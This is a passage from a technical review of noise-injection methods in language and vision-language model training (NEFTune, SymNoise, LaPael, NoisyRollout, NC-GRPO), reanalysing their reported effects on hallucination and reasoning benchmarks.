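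NEFTune's scale mattered little too. Jain and colleagues draw each number from between −1 and 1 and multiply it by α/√(Ld), where L is the number of tokens and d is the length of an embedding. With α at 5, 100 tokens and 4,096 numbers per embedding, the noise on each number has a standard deviation of about 0.0045. A text four times as long gets half as much noise per token. The table shows how often ChatGPT preferred the trained Llama 2 model's answer to that of an older OpenAI model, after training on three instruction datasets:

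| Noise | Alpaca | Evol-Instruct | OpenPlatypus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.26% | 62.55% | 57.20% |
| Uniform, α = 5 | 62.55% | 67.58% | 60.99% |
| Uniform, α = 10 | 61.18% | 65.59% | 60.62% |
| Uniform, α = 15 | 61.86% | 66.58% | 61.74% |
| Gaussian, α = 5 | 60.93% | 65.09% | 59.13% |

Tripling α makes the theoretical penalty nine times stronger, but the scores hardly changed. NoiseFiT's factual scores also differed little between a base of 0.01 and a base of 0.1. In these cases, the size of the penalty poorly predicts the benefit.

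Jain and colleagues conclude from these figures that uniform noise works slightly better than Gaussian. But a standard Gaussian draw has three times the variance of a uniform draw between −1 and 1. If they used a standard Gaussian, their Gaussian noise at α = 5 would be as strong as uniform noise at α = 8.7, and it would be fairer to compare it with the uniform row for α = 10. The average gap would then fall from 2.0 points to 0.7.

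*Understanding and Improving Noisy Embedding Techniques in Instruction Finetuning* (Yadav, 2025) also finds, both theoretically and empirically, that Gaussian and uniform noise perform comparably. This fits the small-noise theory, in which only the variance matters. However, *End-to-End Breast Cancer Radiotherapy Planning via LMMs with Consistency Embedding* (2023) reports better results with uniform noise in the embeddings, and a clear drop in performance on outside data when the noise was too strong. The choice of a Gaussian is probably one of the least important parts of NoiseFiT.

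SymNoise is meant to control curvature more strictly. Pairing each noise vector with its exact opposite cancels the effect of the loss's slope within each pair instead of over many draws, which makes the estimate of the curvature less erratic. Yadav and Singh report a preference score of 69.04% with Llama 2 and Alpaca, 4.35 points above NEFTune. The test has 805 instructions, so if the two sets of results are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 2.3 points, which makes the lead suggestive but not conclusive.

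### Preferred answers and true answers

Few of these experiments measured truthfulness. The results for LNSR, R-Drop and HyPe don't measure it, since a model can judge grammar or paraphrases well and still invent facts. The main results for NEFTune and SymNoise come from AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 picks the better of two answers, one from the model being tested and one from an older OpenAI model.

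The judge's preference depends partly on length. NEFTune lengthened the average answer from 375 to 1,061 characters for the Llama 2 model trained on Alpaca. To test whether length explained the gain, Jain and colleagues asked a Llama 1 model fine-tuned without noise for long and comprehensive answers. Its score rose from 32.36% to 48.01%, about halfway to NEFTune's 61.99%. Forcing the model to keep writing raised the score only to 38.58%. Length therefore doesn't explain the whole gain.

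Longer answers also contain more claims that could be false. Jain and colleagues illustrate NEFTune's better explanations with an answer about quantum computing, which includes the claim that entanglement allows large amounts of data to travel quickly across networks. This is wrong, because entanglement alone cannot send data. The shorter answer from plain fine-tuning doesn't mention networks. One example proves little, but it shows how a judge could reward an answer for false detail.

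Jain and colleagues checked TruthfulQA, and the scores stayed stable. This is the only direct test of truthfulness among the main results of these earlier methods, and it gives no sign that embedding noise reduces hallucination. Their proposed mechanism is still relevant, though. They suggest that a model trained with noise overfits less to the wording of the training data and so keeps more of the base model's knowledge. Their noise-trained model fitted its training answers less closely and had a slightly lower loss on a different instruction dataset.

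NEFTune's gain may also shrink under LoRA, which NoiseFiT uses. When Jain and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on Alpaca with a memory-saving form of LoRA, NEFTune raised the model's preference score, as judged by ChatGPT, by at most 4.7 points, compared with 14.3 points when they trained all the weights. The 13-billion-parameter version gained up to 10.2 points with LoRA, so a larger model may keep more of the benefit. The LoRA runs lasted one epoch instead of three, which may also have reduced the gains.

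LaPael comes closest to testing factual knowledge. Kang and colleagues want a model to learn a fact from a document and then answer questions about it. Training on many paraphrases helps, but generating them is expensive, so they teach the model to imitate paraphrasing internally:

1. Another language model paraphrases a set of training sentences, keeping the fact in each one the same.
2. A small added network in the early layers learns to generate noise. It trains until the noisy hidden states for a sentence vary in the same way as the hidden states for its paraphrases.
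3. The main model then trains on new documents with this noise, and nobody has to paraphrase them.

LaPael multiplies each activation by (1 − m) + m · z, where z is random and m is a learned number between 0 and 1 for each token. With m at 0.5 and z at 1.2, an activation grows by 10%. Kang and colleagues train m to be near 0 for names, because adding noise to a name like "United States" could change the fact. NoiseFiT doesn't reduce the noise for names. Its noise also barely changes large activations, whereas LaPael's noise increases with the size of the activation.

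On question-answering tests, LaPael beat plain fine-tuning, training on paraphrases, and earlier noise methods including NEFTune. This suggests that noise that imitates paraphrasing can help a model learn facts. The result is weaker support for NoiseFiT, because its random noise carries no information about meaning. Learning new facts also doesn't necessarily reduce fabrication, since it can damage a model's knowledge of old ones.

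### A moving target or a frozen one

Kaplan and colleagues protected old facts without noise. They used a KL penalty whose targets come from a frozen copy of the model, whereas NoiseFiT takes its targets from the current model. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and the model gave the right one a probability of 70% when they froze the copy, but further training has lowered it to 50%. The frozen copy's target is still 70%, so the KL penalty is 0.08 and pushes the probability back up.

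With NoiseFiT's soft loss at a temperature of 1, the target has also fallen to 50%. The loss is zero without noise. Weak noise at a late layer makes it positive, but it pushes equally towards both answers. If the probability of the right answer drops below 50%, the loss pushes it down further, because confident predictions are less sensitive to noise.

The difference also explains why the losses behave so differently without cross-entropy. A model trained only to match a frozen copy of itself keeps its original predictions, but one trained only to match its current predictions has no fixed target and can drift arbitrarily far from them, as happened in the 2026 ablation.

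An experiment could combine the two ideas by comparing the noisy pass with the frozen copy's clean predictions, then repeat the training without noise. If both versions protected old facts equally well, the noise would be unnecessary. With LoRA, the frozen copy would take little extra memory because the trainer would store only a second version of the small correction.

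## Experiments in vision-language models

Researchers have also tried adding noise to vision-language models, which take an image along with text. These models usually hallucinate by describing something that isn't in the image. Avoiding this error depends on interpreting the image correctly rather than recalling a fact. Noise could therefore reduce these errors without reducing the kind that NoiseFiT targets.

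A typical vision-language model has a vision encoder, which turns the image into a set of vectors, and a small projection layer, which converts those vectors into visual tokens in the same format as word embeddings. A language model then processes these tokens together with the question. Researchers can add noise to the pixels, the visual tokens or the language model's hidden states.

Several of the experiments measure hallucination with POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about the objects in 500 photographs, such as "Is there a chair in the image?" It has three sets of 3,000 questions, half with the answer yes. The yes questions are the same in all three sets, but the absent objects in the no questions were chosen differently for each: at random, from common objects, or from objects that often appear alongside those in the image.

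Neuhaus and Hein (2025) rechecked POPE's answer labels in *RePOPE* and found that 9.3% of the "yes" labels were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of the "no" labels. Correcting the labels noticeably changed the ranking of models. Differences of a few tenths of a point on POPE therefore mean little, even with thousands of questions.

### Noise on the visual tokens

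An early method, from *NoiseBoost* (2024), adds Gaussian noise to the visual tokens just before they enter the language model. The paper attributes hallucination to models relying too much on words. For example, a model that has just described a man walking down a street may add more pedestrians because streets usually have them. Noise makes the image harder to read, which should force the model to attend more to it during training.

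The opposite is also plausible, because a model may guess more from the text when its image information is less reliable. The paper illustrates the intended effect with attention maps for a street scene, in which the model trained with noise spread its attention more evenly.

The noise has a scale of 0.5 and is applied half of the time. Supervised training uses only the cross-entropy loss, so it resembles the control that NoiseFiT lacks, though in a different kind of model. The table also includes preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

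| Model and training | POPE without noise | POPE with noise |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, supervised | 87.2 | 88.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B, supervised | 88.3 | 88.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5, preference training | 86.3 | 87.2 |

The strength of the noise made little difference. All ten settings with noise scored between 87.8 and 88.4 on the 7B model. A scale of 0.1 with noise applied only a tenth of the time scored 88.1, achieving three quarters of the full gain. The small-noise formula gives that setting an average penalty 125 times weaker. Either very little noise is enough, or the single noise-free run scored unusually low.

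Other disturbances did about as well on POPE. Randomly changing the image's colours gave 88.6, and dropout on the visual tokens gave 88.0. Gaussian noise on the pixels lowered the score to 86.0, perhaps because it can hide small objects. Noise on the text embeddings alone gave 87.9, but most of the model's other scores were lower than with noise-free training. This is discouraging for text-only methods, although NEFTune did not cause a similar drop.

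Human annotators also checked detailed descriptions of 1,000 images written by another model, QwenVL. The model trained with noise got 540 fully correct, which *NoiseBoost* describes as 8.1% higher than the QwenVL-Chat baseline. The baseline got about 459 if that figure is in percentage points, or about 500 if it is relative. A difference of 81 would be very unlikely to arise by chance, but a difference of 40 would be less than twice its standard error. If the baseline was the released chat model, rather than one trained on the same data without noise, some of the gain could also come from the extra training.

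### Learned noise and stable features

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Explore How to Inject Beneficial Noise in MLLMs*, train a small network that takes the image and text features and outputs a mean and a spread for each number in the visual features. The method draws Gaussian noise with that mean and spread and adds it to the visual features during both training and inference. Because the learned mean needn't be zero, part of this "noise" is an ordinary learned correction.

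The only hallucination test was POPE, and the gains were small. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL rose from 86.32 to 86.95, and the 7-billion-parameter version rose from 87.01 to 87.41. The smaller model reached 88.50 with MoRA, a fine-tuning method without noise. LLaVA-1.5 scored 86.9 with the learned noise and 87.2 with another noise-free method.

Zhu and colleagues also tried plain Gaussian noise on the 3B model. With this noise, the model averaged 71.48 on four general benchmarks, compared with 71.89 for the learned noise and 71.04 for the original model. They conclude that the guidance in the noise matters, not its randomness, but plain noise produced about half of the learned noise's small gain.

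Sarker, Sultan and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Mitigation for Large Vision-Language Models via Implicit Feature Stabilization*, found that stronger disturbances to an image made its features vary more and the model hallucinate more. Their method, INFUSE, trains directly for stable features. It hides random parts of each image in 100 different ways, averages the resulting features, and pulls the features of the full image towards that average.

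INFUSE lowered the share of mentioned objects that weren't in the image from 7.8% to 4.2% in LLaVA-1.5, from 8.3% to 3.1% in LLaVA-1.6 and from 5.9% to 2.9% in Qwen3-VL. These improvements are much larger than noise alone has produced, but INFUSE also trains on truthful and hallucinated captions and matches images to their captions. This training provides direct information about what is true, which Gaussian noise doesn't. Sarker and colleagues also prove that stable features limit how far a disturbance can change the hallucination rate, but note that this doesn't guarantee a lower rate.

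### Group-based reinforcement learning

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has a model write several answers, called rollouts, to the same question. In the simplest version, a rule gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The trainer converts each reward r into an advantage:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training then makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If 10 of 12 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 0.45 and each wrong one has −2.24. If all 12 are right or all 12 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Random sampling normally makes the answers vary, and noise can make them vary more.

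Liu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *NoisyRollout*, added Gaussian noise to the image for half of the rollouts and updated the model as if every answer were a response to the clean image. They trained Qwen2.5-VL on 2,100 geometry problems and tested hallucination with HallusionBench, which covers visual illusions and answers that rely on language instead of the image. The 7B model scored 72.1% and the 32B model 73.5%, compared with 69.8% and 72.3% for GRPO without noise.

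Much of the gain from training only recovers accuracy lost by prompting the model to reason. Before reinforcement learning, the 7B model scored 71.2% on HallusionBench when it answered directly, but 64.6% when the prompt asked it to reason first. After training with noise, it scored 72.1% with reasoning, 0.9 points above the original model's direct answers.

The benefit seems to require more than extra randomness, since GRPO without noise averaged at most 56.7% across six benchmarks at any sampling temperature, compared with 58.5% for NoisyRollout. Strong noise is risky, though. The best starting strength was 500 on the scale that Liu, Ni and colleagues use. At 550, accuracy on held-out geometry problems fell from 54.9% to 39.6%, and at 600 training broke down. Keeping the noise at full strength instead of gradually reducing it lowered geometry accuracy to 43.9%.

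In *NoisyGRPO*, Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2025) instead vary the strength of the image noise across all rollouts and lower the advantage of answers to noisier images. They tested the method on image descriptions, which are closer to ordinary use than yes-or-no questions. Qwen2.5-VL 7B had a hallucination rate of 27.5% before training, 28.9% after GRPO and 23.9% after NoisyGRPO. For the 3B model, the rate was 44.6% after GRPO and 44.3% after NoisyGRPO.

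Some of the reduction in hallucination may come from the models describing less of each image. The 7B model's descriptions covered slightly less of what was in the images (63.2% against 64.3%). The 3B model's hallucination rate ranged from 37.5% to 44.3% depending on how closely an answer had to match the reference to earn a reward, and the lowest rate came with the lowest coverage. When trained with image noise but without the adjusted advantages, the model learned worse than it did with ordinary GRPO.

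### NC-GRPO: noise after the last layer

Jerge, Pelczar and Downes (2026), in *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels*, moved the noise from the image to the language model's hidden states. Their method, Noise-Contrastive GRPO (NC-GRPO), takes its noise site from NoisyCoconut and otherwise follows NoisyRollout closely. For each question:

1. The model reads the image and question and writes six answers without noise.
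2. It reads them again for six more answers. Each time, the trainer adds fresh noise to the hidden states that come out of the last layer.
3. The model chooses its first token from the noisy hidden state, then writes the rest of the answer without noise.
4. The trainer scores all 12 answers and calculates their advantages as one group.
5. It updates the model using clean hidden states only.

The noisy hidden state is

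h̃ = h + σₖ · (‖h‖ / √d) · ε

where ‖h‖ is the length of the hidden state, d is its number of coordinates, and ε is a vector of Gaussian draws with a standard deviation of 1. The length of ε is close to √d, so the noise vector's length is close to σₖ‖h‖. A scale of 0.2 therefore means a relative perturbation of about 20%, however large the hidden state is. With 3,500 coordinates, the actual length typically varies by only about 1%.

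The scale falls during the 60 training steps. At step k it is

σₖ = σ₀ · (1 − sigmoid(30 · (k − 40) / 60))

where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). With a starting scale σ₀ of 0.2, this gives:

| Step | 1 | 30 | 35 | 40 | 45 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise scale | 0.200 | 0.199 | 0.185 | 0.100 | 0.015 | 0.001 | almost 0 |

The noise stays near full strength for the first half of training and is almost absent for the last ten steps.

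The trainer adds noise to the hidden state at the end of the prompt, after the last layer, so the noise directly affects only the logits for the first generated token. By then, each layer has already stored the information about the prompt that later tokens will use through attention, so that information contains no noise. A different first token can still change the rest of the answer.

Even noise with 20% of the hidden state's length may not often change the first word of an answer, because only a small part of it (typically about 0.3% of the hidden state's length) falls along the direction that separates two candidate tokens. If the model nearly always opens its answers the same way, most noisy rollouts will start like the clean ones.

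Jerge and colleagues argue that mixing clean and noisy answers in one group rewards robustness. They split each answer's advantage into a comparison within its half of the group and a "contrast" between the halves. The contrast favours clean answers when noise lowers the average reward. The algebra is correct, but the two parts add up to the ordinary advantage. If 10 of the 12 answers in a group are right, each right answer has an advantage of 0.45, whether or not it began with noise.

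The noise can still give the model something to learn from by producing a wrong answer when all the clean ones are right, or a right answer when they are all wrong. But no part of the loss penalises the model for changing its output under noise, whereas NoiseFiT's soft and consistency losses do.

### Hallucination and reasoning scores

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-VL 7B on the same geometry problems as NoisyRollout. The reasoning average below covers HallusionBench and four sets of visual maths problems. All scores are percentages.

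| Test | GRPO without noise | Image noise | NC-GRPO, scale 0.2 | NC-GRPO, scale 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HallusionBench | 70.2 | 70.7 | 71.3 | 71.0 |
| POPE | 86.8 | 86.5 | 87.0 | 85.9 |
| Reasoning average | 52.0 | 56.2 | 53.0 | 53.5 |
| Held-out geometry problems | 52.9 | 52.1 | 53.9 | 53.7 |

The evidence that NC-GRPO reduces hallucination is weak. Its 1.1-point gain on HallusionBench isn't statistically significant. On POPE, the gain over training without noise is 0.2 points, or about 18 questions out of 9,000. The significant POPE result (p = 0.007) comes from a comparison with image noise, which scored slightly below noise-free training.

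Even that result is fragile. Jerge and colleagues ran about 15 significance tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, and they call p-values between 0.006 and 0.05 only suggestive. If they used all three sets of POPE questions, each question whose correct answer is yes would appear three times. The model always picks its most likely token in these evaluations, so it would give the same answer each time, and the significance test would count one disagreement as three.

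The NC-GRPO paper also describes hallucination as the area where image noise does worse than ordinary GRPO. Image noise scored 0.3 points lower on POPE but 0.5 points higher on HallusionBench. The NoisyRollout paper reported a HallusionBench gain of 2.3 points from image noise with the same model and training problems. The two papers used different scoring methods, but noise-free GRPO scored almost the same under both, so scoring probably doesn't explain the gap. Because the gain from image noise varied this much between two sets of experiments, NC-GRPO's gain of 1.1 points from a single run is hard to interpret.

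The evidence for better reasoning is stronger. At a scale of 0.2, the reasoning average rose by 1.0 point (p = 0.001), and by 0.7 points (p = 0.09) in a second run with a different random seed. A scale of 0.5 gave NC-GRPO's best average, 53.5% (p < 0.0001).

The stronger noise also significantly reduced performance across five benchmarks of general ability (p = 0.0007), a result that would remain significant after correcting for 15 statistical tests. Among the five, POPE, which measures object hallucination, fell by 0.9 points and AI2D, which tests understanding of science diagrams, fell by 1.4, while the other three scores rose slightly. The reported loss of general ability therefore partly reflects increased object hallucination. At a noise scale of 0.2, the five benchmarks together showed no measurable change (p = 0.89).

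### Noise scale and the opposite-sign test

Average reasoning scores don't rise steadily with the noise scale, although Jerge and colleagues describe it as a dial that trades general ability for reasoning. The average was 53.0% at a scale of 0.2, 52.4% at 0.3, 50.7% at 0.4 and 53.5% at 0.5. The drop at 0.4 comes entirely from WeMath, one of the maths benchmarks.

The researchers also trained with opposite-sign pairs, as in SymNoise, to find out what makes the noise useful. They paired each noisy answer that started from a disturbance of +ε with one that started from −ε, which kept each answer's noise as strong and random as before. In another variant, training identified which direction of noise earned more reward and shifted the hidden states in that direction.

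Both variants had a reasoning average of 50.1%, below training without noise. WeMath again has a large influence, as the average of the other four benchmarks shows:

| Training | Reasoning average | WeMath | Average without WeMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 52.0 | 49.1 | 52.8 |
| Independent noise, scale 0.2 | 53.0 | 50.5 | 53.7 |
| Independent noise, scale 0.4 | 50.7 | 40.2 | 53.3 |
| Independent noise, scale 0.5 | 53.5 | 52.1 | 53.8 |
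| Opposite-sign pairs, scale 0.2 | 50.1 | 40.5 | 52.5 |
| Opposite-sign pairs with a learned direction | 50.1 | 37.9 | 53.2 |
| Image noise | 56.2 | 64.3 | 54.1 |

Jerge and colleagues conclude that the noise helps because of its independent randomness, not its amount or direction. Without WeMath, opposite-sign pairs still score 1.2 points below independent noise, which supports part of this conclusion. But the pairs score only slightly below no noise, and the learned direction scores slightly above it. Excluding WeMath also removes most of image noise's lead.

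The test also counts against a curvature explanation. Opposite-sign pairs keep the effect of curvature and remove the effect of slope, so if NC-GRPO helped by smoothing the reward, as its theory also suggests, pairing should have preserved the benefit. The paper acknowledges another possible explanation for the result, which is that rewards within a pair may partly cancel in the group average, leaving the trainer with less variation to learn from. Putting the pairs in separate groups would help distinguish the two explanations, but nobody has run that test.

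### Other models and missing controls

The effect differed between models. All three in the table used a scale of 0.2:

| Model | HallusionBench, without → with noise | Reasoning average, without → with noise | p-value for reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 59.6 → 59.7 | 45.0 → 45.0 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 70.2 → 71.3 | 52.0 → 53.0 | 0.001 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B Thinking | 73.9 → 74.3 | 60.1 → 61.4 | below 0.0001 |

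The Thinking model already produces long chains of reasoning, so its gain suggests that noise adds a kind of variety that long reasoning doesn't provide. However, it gained only 0.4 points on HallusionBench.

For the 3B model, a 2.5-point gain on WeMath was partly offset in the overall result by a 2.1-point drop on MathVerse, another maths benchmark. Both changes had p-values below 0.05. Jerge and colleagues suggest that a model may need a certain capacity to benefit, but they used the 7B model's noise scale without retuning it. The opposite changes could also reflect variation between training runs, which their significance tests don't measure.

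Only three configurations, all of the 7B model, had a second seed: no noise, independent noise at 0.2 and opposite-sign pairs. The hallucination results come from single runs, and every model belongs to the Qwen family. Jerge and colleagues say they are testing other families and searching for the right noise scale separately in each. The method could also work in text-only models, but they haven't tried it there.

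The most important missing control is raising the sampling temperature for the first token only. NC-GRPO's noise acts only through that token, so sampling it more randomly might work just as well. NoisyRollout's temperature experiments don't test this, because they changed the temperature for every token and compared that with image noise.

### Why the noise scales aren't comparable

NC-GRPO's 0.2 looks like twice NoiseFiT's 0.1, but the two numbers measure different things:

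| | NoiseFiT, base 0.1 | NC-GRPO, scale 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the number | one of six factors that set the noise | the relative perturbation itself |
| Relative perturbation | roughly 3% to 25% per noisy layer by the earlier estimate, depending on entropy | about 20% at the start of training |
| Coordinates affected | mostly those near the median | all equally |
| Site | hidden states of selected layers | output of the last layer |
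| Predictions directly affected | every token in the training text | first generated token only |
| Role in the loss | the loss compares noisy and clean predictions | the loss uses clean hidden states only |

A smaller relative perturbation can have a larger effect in NoiseFiT than in NC-GRPO, because NoiseFiT's noise usually passes through later layers. NC-GRPO's results therefore can't show whether Khadangi and colleagues chose too much or too little noise. Adding noise inside the layers in NC-GRPO, where it would reach the stored attention information, would give a closer comparison, but Jerge and colleagues leave this for future work.
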